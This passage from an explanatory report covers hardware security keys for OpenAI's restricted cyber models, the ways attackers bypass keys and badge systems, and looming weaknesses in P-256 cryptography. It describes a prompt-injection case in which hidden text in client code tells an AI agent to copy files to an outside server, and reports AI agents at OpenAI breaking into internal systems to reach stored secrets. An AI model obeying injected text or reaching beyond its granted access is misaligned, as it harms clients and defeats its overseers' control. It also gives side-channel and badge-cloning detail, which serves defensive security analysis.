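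Automated jobs instead reach a model through an API (application programming interface) and identify themselves with an API key, which is a string of text, not a device. For Daybreak, an administrator of an approved organisation enables access for a particular project, then enables the model, then creates or refreshes the project's API key. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* allows "approved users or services" to use a key from that project, so a service can scan code overnight without anybody there to touch a security key.

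| Who or what is asking | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT user | No hardware key; Advanced Account Security is optional and accepts software passkeys |
| Individual Daybreak member, including one in a Business or Team workspace | Advanced Account Security with at least one qualifying hardware key |
| Employee of an organisation with Daybreak access | The organisation's own onboarding terms; in spring 2026, an assurance of phishing-resistant single sign-on was enough |
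| Program using an organisation's API project | An API key from a project that an administrator has enabled |

Some restricted models have limited how programs can access them. According to OpenAI's help page, Codex users have to sign in with a ChatGPT account to use the older GPT-5.5-Cyber and can't use an API key, although approved customers can call the model directly through the API.

### A touch at every request, or only at login?

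In *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, the research and advisory firm Forrester argues that applying hardware keys to the API puts OpenAI in a dilemma. If every request needs a key, nobody can fully automate the work. If one login is enough for many requests, a thief can steal the session and make requests without the key.

The first option would be unworkable for most software. Suppose a company's system sends the model 10,000 requests a day to check changes to its code. At three seconds a touch, somebody would spend more than eight hours a day touching a security key. Forrester also warns of trouble in emergencies, when a company may need the model at once and the person with the key may be asleep.

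OpenAI's published arrangement avoids this by accepting the second risk. As with a stolen session, anyone who copies an API key can generally use it until somebody revokes it or another control blocks the request. Any service that keeps its users logged in has a version of this exposure, although Forrester calls it "unique to the OpenAI case".

Still, a service can make a stolen session less useful by keeping sessions short. If a thief steals a 30-day session at a random moment and can't renew it, it will work for another 15 days on average. A 12-hour session would work for another six hours. These lengths are illustrative, because OpenAI does not publish its real ones. For the API, OpenAI tells organisations to confine both requests and credentials to the approved internal project, which limits what a stolen API key can access.

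Another approach ties the session to the computer the user logged in on. Google Cloud promotes this method, Device Bound Session Credentials, as a defence against malware that copies session data for use on an attacker's own device. It addresses part of Forrester's objection, but it protects less against malware that operates from the victim's computer.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security keys that OpenAI offers at a discount, claims that a tap ensures "high-consequence AI actions are authorized by a verified human", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models*. Yubico profits from the requirement, and its claim doesn't match how the requirement works. The member taps the key at login, after which an AI agent may act for hours without another tap. The login also shows only that somebody touched the key and perhaps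 entered its PIN.

A tap could authorise a single action if the service requested a new signature just before carrying it out. Requiring this only for rare and dangerous actions, such as starting a test against a live system, would avoid most of the delay. OpenAI's published rule doesn't include such a step. For Codex, the company instead encourages Daybreak customers to use automatic review, in which software assesses actions that need elevated permissions and can block risky ones.

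### Anthropic, Google and other developers

As of early October 2026, no other major developer appears to have published a similar rule for outside users of its restricted models. Anthropic also limits Mythos to vetted users, but it doesn't seem to have published a requirement that they log in with a hardware key. Google makes its own security key, the Titan, and recommends keys and passkeys to its cloud customers for general account security, but that advice includes no rule for restricted AI models.

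Their restricted models may still have secure logins, since a developer that admits only a few organisations can put its security terms in private contracts or check each customer's systems before granting access. But outsiders can't compare these arrangements with OpenAI's, and researchers can't tell before applying whether they will need to buy a key.

### Price, supply and disability

OpenAI and Yubico sell a pair of keys. One is small enough to stay in a laptop's USB-C port, and the other can also be tapped against a phone. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* gives the price as $68, less than half the retail price. The same amount buys about 2.3 million output tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's API price of $30 per million. A professional who uses the model heavily will hardly notice this cost, but it matters more to a student or to a volunteer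 who maintains free software.

A company with 200 users would pay $13,600 to give each user a pair of keys at the discounted price, if it could get that price. Forrester points out that the company would also have to pay to ship keys to staff and replace lost ones. Companies that already have phishing-resistant single sign-on may not need to buy anything new.

Forrester objects that hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries, which would shut people there out of the most capable models. The discounted pair of keys was at first available only in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, according to OpenAI's help page on the bundle. On 1 September Yubico (2026) extended the offer to ten more countries. Jadhav (2026) lists them in *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries*: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Australia,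 Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico.

People elsewhere can still comply, because OpenAI accepts any compatible FIDO security key, but they may have to pay full price or wait for an import. There seem to be no published figures on how many applicants this has kept out. Some would be excluded even with a key, because OpenAI also said in July that it was restricting access in "high-risk jurisdictions".

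The objection about disability is harder to answer. Forrester notes that people with limited dexterity or vision may struggle with hardware keys. A small key can stay plugged into a laptop, but the user still has to find and touch it. Under the June rule, a member could have used a passkey on a phone and unlocked it with their face. The later requirement for a physical key appears to prevent members from relying on that passkey alone, and OpenAI's public pages don't describe an alternative for those who can't handle a key.

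Forrester suggests software passkeys that stay on one device, a secure way of syncing them, and continuous checks on the user's behaviour and circumstances. This would be cheaper than a hardware key and, for many people, easier. But the first two parts conflict, because a passkey synced to another device no longer stays on one device.

Since both kinds of passkey defeat a look-alike website, the case for hardware depends on how often attackers steal synced passkeys, and how much damage they could do with a restricted model. OpenAI has not published a count of account thefts before and after the change. Yubico argues that hardware keys disrupt the trade in stolen accounts. This is plausible, because a criminal can't send a buyer a copy of the key, but Yubico offers no figures, and a criminal may still be able to sell a stolen session. (Yubico also writes that the mandate covers all members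 of the programme, whereas OpenAI's own text limits it to individuals.)

### Permanent lockout

OpenAI has closed the easy routes to account recovery, which makes honest users more likely to lose their accounts. To illustrate the risk, suppose a user has a 5 percent chance each year of losing or breaking any given security key, and that each loss is independent of the others. The 5 percent is an assumption for easy arithmetic, not a measured rate.

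With one key, the chance of having no working key at some point in the year is 5 percent. With two keys and no replacements, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Replacing a lost key within two weeks lowers the risk to about 0.02 percent. This is the chance of losing at least one of the two keys during the year, about 10 percent, multiplied by the chance of losing the other within the next two weeks, which is 0.05 × 2/52, or about 0.19 percent.

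| Security keys | Chance of having none left at some point in a year | Expected cases per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 50 |
| Two, with no replacement during the year | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Two, with a lost key replaced in two weeks | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| Two, with no replacement and a 0.5% yearly chance of losing both at once | 0.75% | 7.5 |

In the last row, the two losses are not independent. If someone carries a laptop with one key in its port and keeps the other key in the same bag, one thief can take both. Even a small chance of this triples the risk of losing both keys compared with independent losses, so a spare key is much more useful in a drawer at home than in the bag.

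A Daybreak member who loses their only security key doesn't necessarily lose the account. OpenAI requires users to enrol with at least two sign-in methods, so the member must also have another, such as a passkey on a phone, which should still open the account. A careful member would then remove the lost key from the account, but this leaves no qualifying hardware key, and OpenAI can withdraw the Daybreak approval until the member adds a new one. The member might be without the restricted models until a replacement arrives.

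To lose the account permanently, a user has to lose both sign-in methods and the recovery keys. If each has a 5 percent chance of loss in a year, and again the losses are independent and the user replaces nothing, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The risk is higher for users who store the recovery keys on the laptop that holds one of their passkeys. OpenAI warns that users who lose all three may never regain access to their accounts, and a Daybreak member would presumably have to apply again from a new account.

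A support desk that could restore access would help these users, but attackers could deceive its staff. OpenAI might reduce that risk by repeating the original identity check, in person or by video, before restoring a member's account. This would take longer and cost more than an ordinary reset, and it would again leave the account vulnerable to forged documents, a problem the key can't solve. For now, a member with only a recovery key left must wait 48 hours, which could be most of the time they have to respond to an attack on the systems they defend.

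## How do attackers get past a security key?

OpenAI's strict recovery rules protect against attackers who bypass the security key. Most attackers probably prefer to bypass it, because extracting a key's secret or breaking its cryptography is much harder than exploiting sessions, backup logins, support staff or the computers the key is used with.

### Stolen sessions

A user taps the key once and may then work for hours. During that time, the browser identifies the user with a session token, usually a long random string that it sends with every request. Anyone who copies the string can use the account from another computer until the session ends. Malware can read tokens from the browser's files, and users sometimes hand them over without knowing it.

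Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company whose employees log in with security keys, has described one attack that the keys stopped and another that got around them. In July 2022, attackers texted at least 76 employees a link to a fake login page. Three employees typed in their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in without the keys. In October 2023, attackers broke into the support system of Okta, which provided Cloudflare's single sign-on. A Cloudflare employee had sent Okta a recording of browser traffic to help diagnose a problem, and the recording contained a working session token. The attackers used the token to enter Cloudflare's systems without a key.

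Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials after the Okta breach but missed four. All four belonged to software rather than people, so using them didn't require anyone to tap a security key. In November, an attacker used them to reach the company's internal wiki and some of its source code.

The main countermeasure is token binding, which Device Bound Session Credentials use to tie a session to one computer. At login, the browser creates a key pair, ideally in the computer's protected chip, and gives the server the public key. The server issues tokens that last only a few minutes. To renew one, the browser must have the chip sign a new challenge, so a thief can't renew a stolen token from another computer.

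Malware that stays on the victim's computer can get around device-bound sessions by requesting signatures from the computer's security chip or sending its requests through the victim's browser. If a service gives ordinary tokens to browsers that don't support device-bound sessions, attackers can steal those instead. Short sessions work in any browser and limit the damage from a stolen token, but they don't prevent the theft, and they interrupt people's work with extra logins.

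### Weaker logins, support desks and new keys

If a service accepts either a security key or a texted code, an attacker can go after the code. The attacker may first have to make the service offer the weaker method. In August 2025, the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a phishing page that posed as a browser without security key support when it contacted Microsoft's login service. The service then offered other login methods, which the page could relay. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique.

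A month earlier another security company, Expel, wrongly reported that criminals had got past security keys with a QR code for signing in from a phone. It later corrected the report, because the attackers had obtained a password but had not got into the account.

A service can defeat this attack by removing the weaker methods everywhere, including from its phone app and recovery page. But users who lose their keys then have to call the support desk, and attackers can call too. Okta warned in August 2023 that callers had persuaded support staff at several of its American customers to reset every login factor on highly privileged accounts, which removed any security keys protecting them.

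Before resetting a privileged account, a company can require staff to call the requester back on a number already on file or to get a manager's confirmation. Video calls have become a less reliable check. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. Checking identity in person is safest, but it is slow and expensive for a company with remote staff.

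An attacker who gets in once may try to register their own key. If this works, a stolen session that lasts hours becomes access that lasts until somebody notices the extra key. Attestation doesn't help, because the attacker can buy a genuine key of an approved model. The service should instead require a fresh signature from an existing key before it accepts a new one, and notify the owner through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. It also needs an exception for people who have lost every key, and an attacker can claim to be one of them.

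### A signature the user did not intend

Most security keys have a light and a touch sensor but no screen. When the light blinks, the user has to trust the computer about what the key will sign.

Malware on a user's computer can trick them into approving a login they didn't start. Suppose the user is logging in to their email while malware starts a login to an AI service in the background. The malware sends its request to the key first, so when the light blinks and the user taps, the malware receives a valid signature for the AI service. The email login then prompts for another tap, and the user assumes the first one failed. Origin binding doesn't prevent this, because malware that controls the computer can give the key any web address.

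A trusted display, a small screen on the key that the computer can't alter, would help by showing users what they are about to approve. The first version of WebAuthn included an optional feature for displaying and signing a transaction, but browsers didn't adopt it and W3C dropped it from the next version.

A trusted display is useful only if it shows something that a person can understand and will take the time to read. People who hold cryptocurrency often use signing devices with screens. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, where several people had to approve the transfer on hardware devices. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so it showed a routine transfer. The devices received the real transaction, but their small screens displayed it in a form that was hard to interpret.

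### What a tap proves

A valid signature with the user-presence flag proves that someone touched the key while it was answering a particular challenge, but not that the person read the request, understood it or wanted what followed.

A tap on a security key is even weaker evidence of human oversight when software sends the requests. Suppose a Daybreak member taps a key at 9:00, asks an AI agent to look for flaws in a client's code and goes to a meeting. By noon the agent has sent 400 requests. The tap is evidence that somebody was with the key at 9:00, but it doesn't show whether anybody saw the requests.

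An attacker might not need to steal anything if they can hide text in the client's code that tells the agent to copy files to an outside server. This attack is known as prompt injection. The login was genuine, so if the agent obeys, its request comes from the right computer, in a valid session, under an approved account.

To tie a tap to a single action, the service would generate a challenge, record which action it stands for (say, one test against one named server), and carry out only that action when the signature arrives. The agent could not switch to another target after the user approved. But an agent that controls the browser may be able to show the user a false description before the tap. A description sent to the user's phone would be harder to falsify, since the agent would have to control the phone too.

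Even a perfect display only helps if the person reads it. If the agent asks for approval forty times a day and thirty-nine of the requests are routine, many people will approve the fortieth without reading it. This is another reason to require taps only for rare actions. The service can also give the agent a separate session with fewer permissions, so that most of its actions need no approval and can't do much harm.

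Agents may also find credentials that don't require a tap. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the company's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Secrets such as API keys and service passwords work for whoever holds them, so a company has to keep them out of an agent's reach or make them expire quickly.

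### Extracting the secret from a key

An attacker with physical access to a security key can try to copy its private key. NinjaLab, a French security company, has shown twice that this is possible with popular models. Both attacks used a side channel, which is information that leaks from a chip's physical behaviour. A chip's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, so a probe held close to the chip can pick up hints about those numbers.

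Both attacks went after a number that the key uses once and throws away. In ECDSA, the signature scheme most security keys use, the key picks a new random number k for each signature. It uses k to compute a value r, and then computes:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Here h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. All the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime n, so only remainders count and division means multiplying by an inverse. The signature consists of r and s, which the attacker can see. Anyone who also learns k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

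d = (s × k − h) ÷ r

Suppose n = 23, the private key d = 7, k = 5, h = 10 and r = 3. (A real r would come from the curve.) The security key computes s = (10 + 3 × 7) ÷ 5 = 31 ÷ 5, which is 20 modulo 23, because 20 × 5 = 100 and 31 both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. An attacker who learns that k was 5 can compute (20 × 5 − 10) ÷ 3 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 7, the private key.

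In *A Side Journey to Titan* (2021), Victor Lomné and Thomas Roche attacked Google's Titan key. They obtained partial information about k, the secret random number generated for each signature, from about 6,000 signatures and combined it to find the private key, d. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Roche attacked the YubiKey 5. Software from the chipmaker Infineon took varying amounts of time to divide by k, which revealed enough to recover the private key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications.

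| | Google Titan, 2021 | YubiKey 5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the key | About 10 hours for one account: 4 to open and reseal the case, 6 to measure | A few minutes of measurement, plus opening and resealing |
| Equipment | About $12,000 | About $11,000 |
| Analysis afterwards | Specialist software and skills | About 24 hours, perhaps under one with more development |
| Vendor's response | The chipmaker NXP confirmed the flaw; Google appears not to have recalled the keys | Yubico rated the flaw moderate and had already replaced Infineon's software in new keys |

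The price alone would use up the budget of RAND's SL2 attacker, who has up to $10,000. A crime syndicate with $1 million could afford it easily, and its main difficulty would be taking the key and returning it before the owner noticed. If secrecy doesn't matter, a thief can steal the key and use it, unless it requires a PIN. A clone is valuable because the owner keeps a working key and suspects nothing.

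In either case, the attacker may also need the account's password or the key's PIN. A service that checks the signature counter may detect the clone, though perhaps only after the attacker has logged in. The YubiKey flaw also exposed attestation keys. Yubico warned that someone who recovered one could pass off a fake device as a genuine YubiKey, which would defeat a company's rule that staff use only approved models.

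Yubico couldn't repair the keys it had already sold. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) explains that nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after manufacture, so owners who wanted the fix had to replace the device. The same restriction prevents attackers from installing malicious firmware.

### The December 2026 warnings

A side-channel attack exploits a particular chip, whereas a flaw in the mathematics would affect every chip that uses the same algorithm. On 2 December 2026, the US government issued two statements about discoveries of such flaws.

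The National Security Agency announced in a press release that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography now in use (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The agency called these findings, alongside quantum computing, a significant threat. It urged owners and suppliers of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

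The other came from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office. They wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

These statements differ in tone and audience but don't contradict each other. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the NSA was addressing people who may have to keep equipment running for decades, so even a distant threat gives them reason to act now. A threat can also be immediate without being widespread. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says the company's cryptographers had not been told what the discoveries were, but were working on the assumption that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. High-value targets would be at risk first, and an AI developer's weights are surely among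 them.

The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*), so specialists looked for clues in its technical guidance, which tells operators to find any elliptic curves they use other than P-384 and P-521. Most security keys rely on a smaller curve, P-256. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less confident, because the NSA had already recommended P-384 and large RSA keys in 2025 and might have listed them again without any new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi calls the idea of broken curves a hypothesis (quoted in Cybernews, *No longer a drill*).

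News over the next three days made the worrying interpretation more plausible. On 3 December, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities (details in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*). According to Petersson, Schneier has since written that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, though Schneier did not know the details.

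On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of market turmoil. That is a reason for some caution about the reassurance, although the companies also have a strong interest in not being caught misleading the public.

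Whether a weakness in P-256 matters in practice depends on how much work an attack still takes. The best publicly known attack needs roughly 2¹²⁸ operations. Petersson cites an outside analyst's speculation that a new method might need between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵. For illustration, assume an attacker has 10,000 processors, each doing a billion operations a second:

| Operations needed | Time to find one private key |
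|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | About 3 weeks |
| 2⁸⁵ | About 120,000 years |
| 2¹²⁸ | About 10¹⁸ years |

At the low end, a state could break selected keys within weeks, which would fit Mozilla's assumption. At the high end, even an attacker with a thousand times as many processors would need over a century. No public evidence shows what the true figure is, or whether it falls within this range.

### What a break would mean for logins

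Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later if they find a way to break the encryption. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) distinguishes this danger from forged signatures. If an attacker records a transfer of model weights between two data centres, better encryption next year will not protect that recording.

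An old login is useless to an attacker because the server never accepts the same challenge twice. To forge a new login, the attacker has to compute the private key from the public key and use it before the company retires that key. The computation could take three weeks, since it doesn't have to happen during the login itself. Replacing keys in time therefore gives full protection against future forgeries, whereas new encryption can't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

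A practical attack on P-256 would also make a server's list of public keys worth stealing. The list is harmless today, but an attacker could then derive a private key from each entry. The attacker might not even need the list, because an ECDSA signature and the message it signs are enough to work out a few candidate public keys.

Still, one person's key may not be the best target. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) ties the value of attacking a key to how much it signs for and how long it lasts. A certificate authority's key can sign certificates for any website, so an attacker who broke one could forge the certificates that defeat origin binding. Chrome's deadline therefore protects people with security keys even though it doesn't apply to the keys themselves. A manufacturer's attestation key would be another attractive target.

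### Replacing the keys

ML-DSA will probably replace ECDSA in security keys. It is a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST has standardised in three sizes, the smallest of which is ML-DSA-44.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87, the largest | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

An ML-DSA-44 signature is about 38 times as long as a P-256 signature, and the public key is about 20 times as long. A laptop or a server can easily handle the extra data, but a security key has little memory and a slow chip. Registration is the hardest part because, if the key sends a full attestation, its reply contains a new public key, an attestation signature, and a certificate with another public key and another signature. With ML-DSA-44 throughout, these total 7,464 bytes. CTAP's long-standing USB format allows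 7,609 bytes per message, which leaves 145 bytes for the credential ID, the names and dates in the certificate, and everything else. That is almost certainly too little, so manufacturers will need a new format or a more compact form of attestation.

The larger versions of ML-DSA would make this worse, though there is some reason to want them. ML-DSA depends on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and on 30 November Anthropic published theoretical work on those problems. An official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said this work is separate from the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the new method needs a quantum computer and is still much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. But Anthropic wrote that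 it had less long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind ML-DSA. A group of more than twenty cryptographers recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics where possible.

Owners of different credentials will have to do different things:

| Credential | How it could gain post-quantum signatures |
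|---|---|
| Existing YubiKey | Only by replacement |
| Key with updatable firmware, such as a Nitrokey 3 | Possibly an update, if the chip is powerful enough |
| Synced passkey held in software | An update to the password manager or operating system |
| Passkey in a phone's or laptop's protected chip | Depends on whether the manufacturer can update the chip |
| PIV card or CAC | Generally a new card |

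In every case, the user also has to register a new credential with each service, because the old key pair can't change its algorithm, and the service has to accept the new algorithm. P-384 is a stopgap for some owners. Petersson writes that YubiKeys with firmware 5.6 or later support it, but a user generally can't make a website choose it.

Yubico's *PQC Beta Program* opened on 3 November 2026 for a new key with ML-DSA and a different secure chip. Daybreak members who bought the discounted pair in September will therefore probably have to buy new keys. The beta key is for testing only. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to migrate their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. If that includes staff logins, they will need a production key of this kind within months.

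Security keys are still worth using today despite these attacks. Any competent phisher can steal a password or a texted code, but forging a P-256 signature probably requires the resources of a state, if anyone can do it at all.

### Intrusions at AI developers

No published account of an intrusion at an AI developer appears to involve a cloned security key or a forged signature. The known intrusions exploited ordinary weaknesses, and the accounts often give too little detail to tell whether a key would have helped.

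In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, the New York Times reported in 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. How the hacker got in is not public. A security key would have helped if the hacker phished an employee's password, but not if they stole a session that was already logged in.

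In May 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published an API key on the code-sharing site GitHub. For about two months, it gave access to dozens of private models, including some apparently customised for SpaceX and Tesla. A security company had warned the employee in early March, but the API key still worked at the end of April. Automatic expiry would have helped, but a hardware key would have made no difference, because programs don't need one to use an API key.

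Attackers can also go through a supplier. In November 2025, an attacker took the names and email addresses of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. Mixpanel said the attack began with phishing by text message. OpenAI's own security keys could not have stopped it, though keys for Mixpanel's staff might well have if the attacker was after their logins.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The group got in partly through one member's job at an Anthropic contractor, according to the report. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, which supports the route Bloomberg described but doesn't confirm all the details. If each user had needed their own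 registered hardware key, the others in the group couldn't have logged in as themselves, but the contractor's employee could still have logged in with a valid key and run requests for them.

Vox reported in November 2026 that friendly hackers had got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours, and that a start-up had breached Anthropic's internal Slack workplace chat in under 12 hours. Nelson repeats both claims in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*, an article written with the help of AI tools, but doesn't say how the attackers got in. Without independent confirmation, both claims are best treated as allegations. If the attackers relied on phishing, security keys should have stopped them, provided the accounts allowed no weaker way to log in. If they stole session tokens or deceived a support desk, they could have got in even if the employees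 used keys.

Nelson also describes a case that did not involve logins. Federal prosecutors said an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October after someone found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room, plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had accessed weights, source code or customer data.

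## How do badges control entry to a compute facility, and how do they fail?

Badge systems are meant to limit who can enter a space. In an office, that includes limiting who can bring in a device like the recording device somebody carried into OpenAI's conference room. At a data centre, badges control who can physically reach the machines that hold the weights.

### From the card to the lock

Jones, Williams and Anthi (2026), in *The anatomy of an access control reader*, describe the arrangement that most access systems share:

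1. The cardholder holds a badge near a reader beside the door. The reader's radio field powers the badge, which usually has no battery, and the badge sends back an identifying number.
2. The reader passes the number along a cable to a controller, usually in a locked cabinet on the secure side of the door.
3. The controller looks the number up in its own copy of the database. It checks whether the number exists, whether it may open this door and whether it may do so at this hour. It may also ask for a PIN or fingerprint.
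4. If the checks succeed, the controller releases the lock and reports the entry to a central server.

The server holds the master database and updates the controllers. When an administrator cancels a lost badge, the badge still opens the door until the change reaches the controller.

The controller grants or refuses entry based on a number, and Jones and colleagues point out that it may be unable to verify that the number came from a card. An attacker can therefore copy the card, feed a number into the cable behind the reader, or take over the controller or server. Organisations typically keep this equipment for seven to ten years, so a door may still depend on technology that researchers broke long ago.

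### Cards that send a number and cards that answer a challenge

The simplest contactless badges operate at 125 kHz and send the same number to any reader that powers them. They contain no secret, so one reading is enough to make a copy. Synacktiv (2025), a French security company that breaks into clients' buildings to test them, reports that one tester copied people's badges by posing as a technician who needed to check them. Another found an empty badge box in an office, with the two values needed to make a copy written on it.

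More secure badges answer a challenge, as security keys do, but most of them use a shared secret key instead of a public and private key pair. The card and the door equipment both hold the secret key, and each has to answer a random challenge from the other. DESFire, a card family from the chipmaker NXP, works this way. Jones and colleagues call it the technology of choice for many large organisations and governments.

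The drawback is that the door equipment must hold a secret too. A well-designed system computes each card's key from a single site key and the card's serial number. A thief who extracts one card's key can then copy only that card, but could make a badge for anybody with the site key. The US government's PIV cards can avoid this problem because a door needs only public keys to check their signatures.

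A card's cryptography gives no protection if the reader ignores it. A DESFire card can answer cryptographic challenges, but some systems read only its serial number, which an ordinary reader can get without a key. Synacktiv lists this among the known attacks and stresses that it is not a flaw in the card's protocol.

### How researchers broke the cards

By 2008, NXP's MIFARE Classic was the most widely used contactless smart card in the world. NXP had kept the card's encryption method secret, but researchers reconstructed it by examining the chip's circuits. A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands then showed that an attacker could compute a key in under a second using data from one or two login attempts with a genuine reader. NXP went to court to stop publication and lost. Later attacks required only access to the card for a few minutes or less.

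Many owners kept their MIFARE Classic systems because replacing them was expensive. In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese maker of unlicensed compatible chips, released the FM11RF08S, which resisted every attack then known that used the card alone. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, explains how he defeated it:

- He devised an attack that recovers a key if the same key protects at least three sections of a card's memory, or appears on three cards.
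- He sent the card unusual commands and found an undocumented one that gave access in return for an unknown key. This was a hardware backdoor.
- He used his first attack to recover the backdoor key, which turned out to be the same on every FM11RF08S.

With that key, an attacker can recover all the keys the owner has put on a card, even if every card has different ones. Teuwen's first method took up to three or four hours for some cards, and he then made it five to six times faster. His employer, Quarkslab (2024), says the attack needs a few minutes with the card. It found these chips in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and thinks many owners don't know they have them. A second backdoor key works on older Fudan cards and on some old cards from NXP and Infineon. There appears to be no public report of any of these cards at an AI data centre, but an operator that doesn't know which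 chip its supplier used should test a few badges.

The newest results, from Nye, Teuwen and colleagues (2026), cover cheaper cards also marketed as strongly encrypted, including NXP's MIFARE Ultralight C and Ultralight AES. The researchers used a relay and overwrote part of the card's key, so they had to guess only the rest. In some real installations, this cut the number of possible keys for one common cipher from 2¹¹² to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) or fewer.

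Vingcard (2026), which makes hotel locks, replied that the attack on the AES card requires access to a genuine reader and several cards that share the same unprotected key. It says NXP confirmed that any one of three settings prevents the attack: a separate key for each card, authenticated messages, or a limit on failed attempts. Both companies have products to defend, but independent researchers also recommend separate keys.

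DESFire has held up much better. In a 2026 review, Přeučil, Oswald and Novotný, in *MIFARE DESFire in Practice*, found no known way to clone a card from its second generation (EV1) or later if the system uses encryption. The original version was vulnerable to a side-channel attack, published in 2011, which measured the chip's power use. Since then, the most damaging attacks on door systems have gone after keys outside the card:

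- In 2021, the security company X41 examined a system that generated its AES keys with an ordinary random number function, starting from the time in seconds. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so anyone who knew the year had only that many keys to try, instead of 2¹²⁸. X41 produced a working fake card in about three minutes.
- In 2023, a researcher found a master key written into the software of a New Zealand company's reader. The reader also chose its random numbers from only about 8,000 starting values, which let him forge the login in about three hours.
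- Přeučil and colleagues themselves examined a Czech system in 2024. It gave every card at a site the same keys, so one extracted key would have exposed them all.

| Badge | What an attacker needs to copy it | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 125 kHz proximity card | One reading | None of its functions resist copying |
| MIFARE Classic or compatible card | Minutes with the card, or an exchange with a genuine reader | The encryption method itself |
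| DESFire, with the reader checking only the serial number | One reading | The configuration |
| DESFire EV2 or EV3, with AES and separate card keys | The site key, since no practical attack on the card is known | Relays and key storage |
| PIV card that signs a challenge | The private key inside the card | Relays |

Many current readers accept several generations of badge so that customers can replace them gradually. If an organisation forgets to disable the old type, an attacker may be able to write a valid badge number to a 125 kHz card and use that, without having to break the strongest card the organisation issues.

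### The cable and the controller

The link between reader and controller often uses Wiegand, a convention from the 1980s. One wire carries pulses for zeros and another for ones. In the most common format, a badge number has 26 bits: 8 for the site, 16 for the card and 2 for detecting errors.

Wiegand has no encryption, and the controller can't distinguish the reader from another device on the same wires. An attacker who opens the reader's casing can attach a small device that records valid numbers and replays them later. A DESFire card doesn't prevent this, because the reader finishes checking the card before it sends the number down the cable. Jones and colleagues compared 16 readers using manufacturers' descriptions and found that at least 13 can still use Wiegand.

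Most of those readers can also use the Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP), a newer standard that can encrypt the link and authenticate both ends, but encryption is optional. In 2023, researchers from the security company Bishop Fox showed that a device on the cable could signal to the controller that the reader didn't support encryption, and some controllers would then continue unencrypted. An operator can prevent this by setting the controller to reject unencrypted messages, and can fit readers with a switch that raises an alarm when someone opens the casing. Přeučil and colleagues also advise storing the master key in the controller rather than the reader, which is on the public side of the door.

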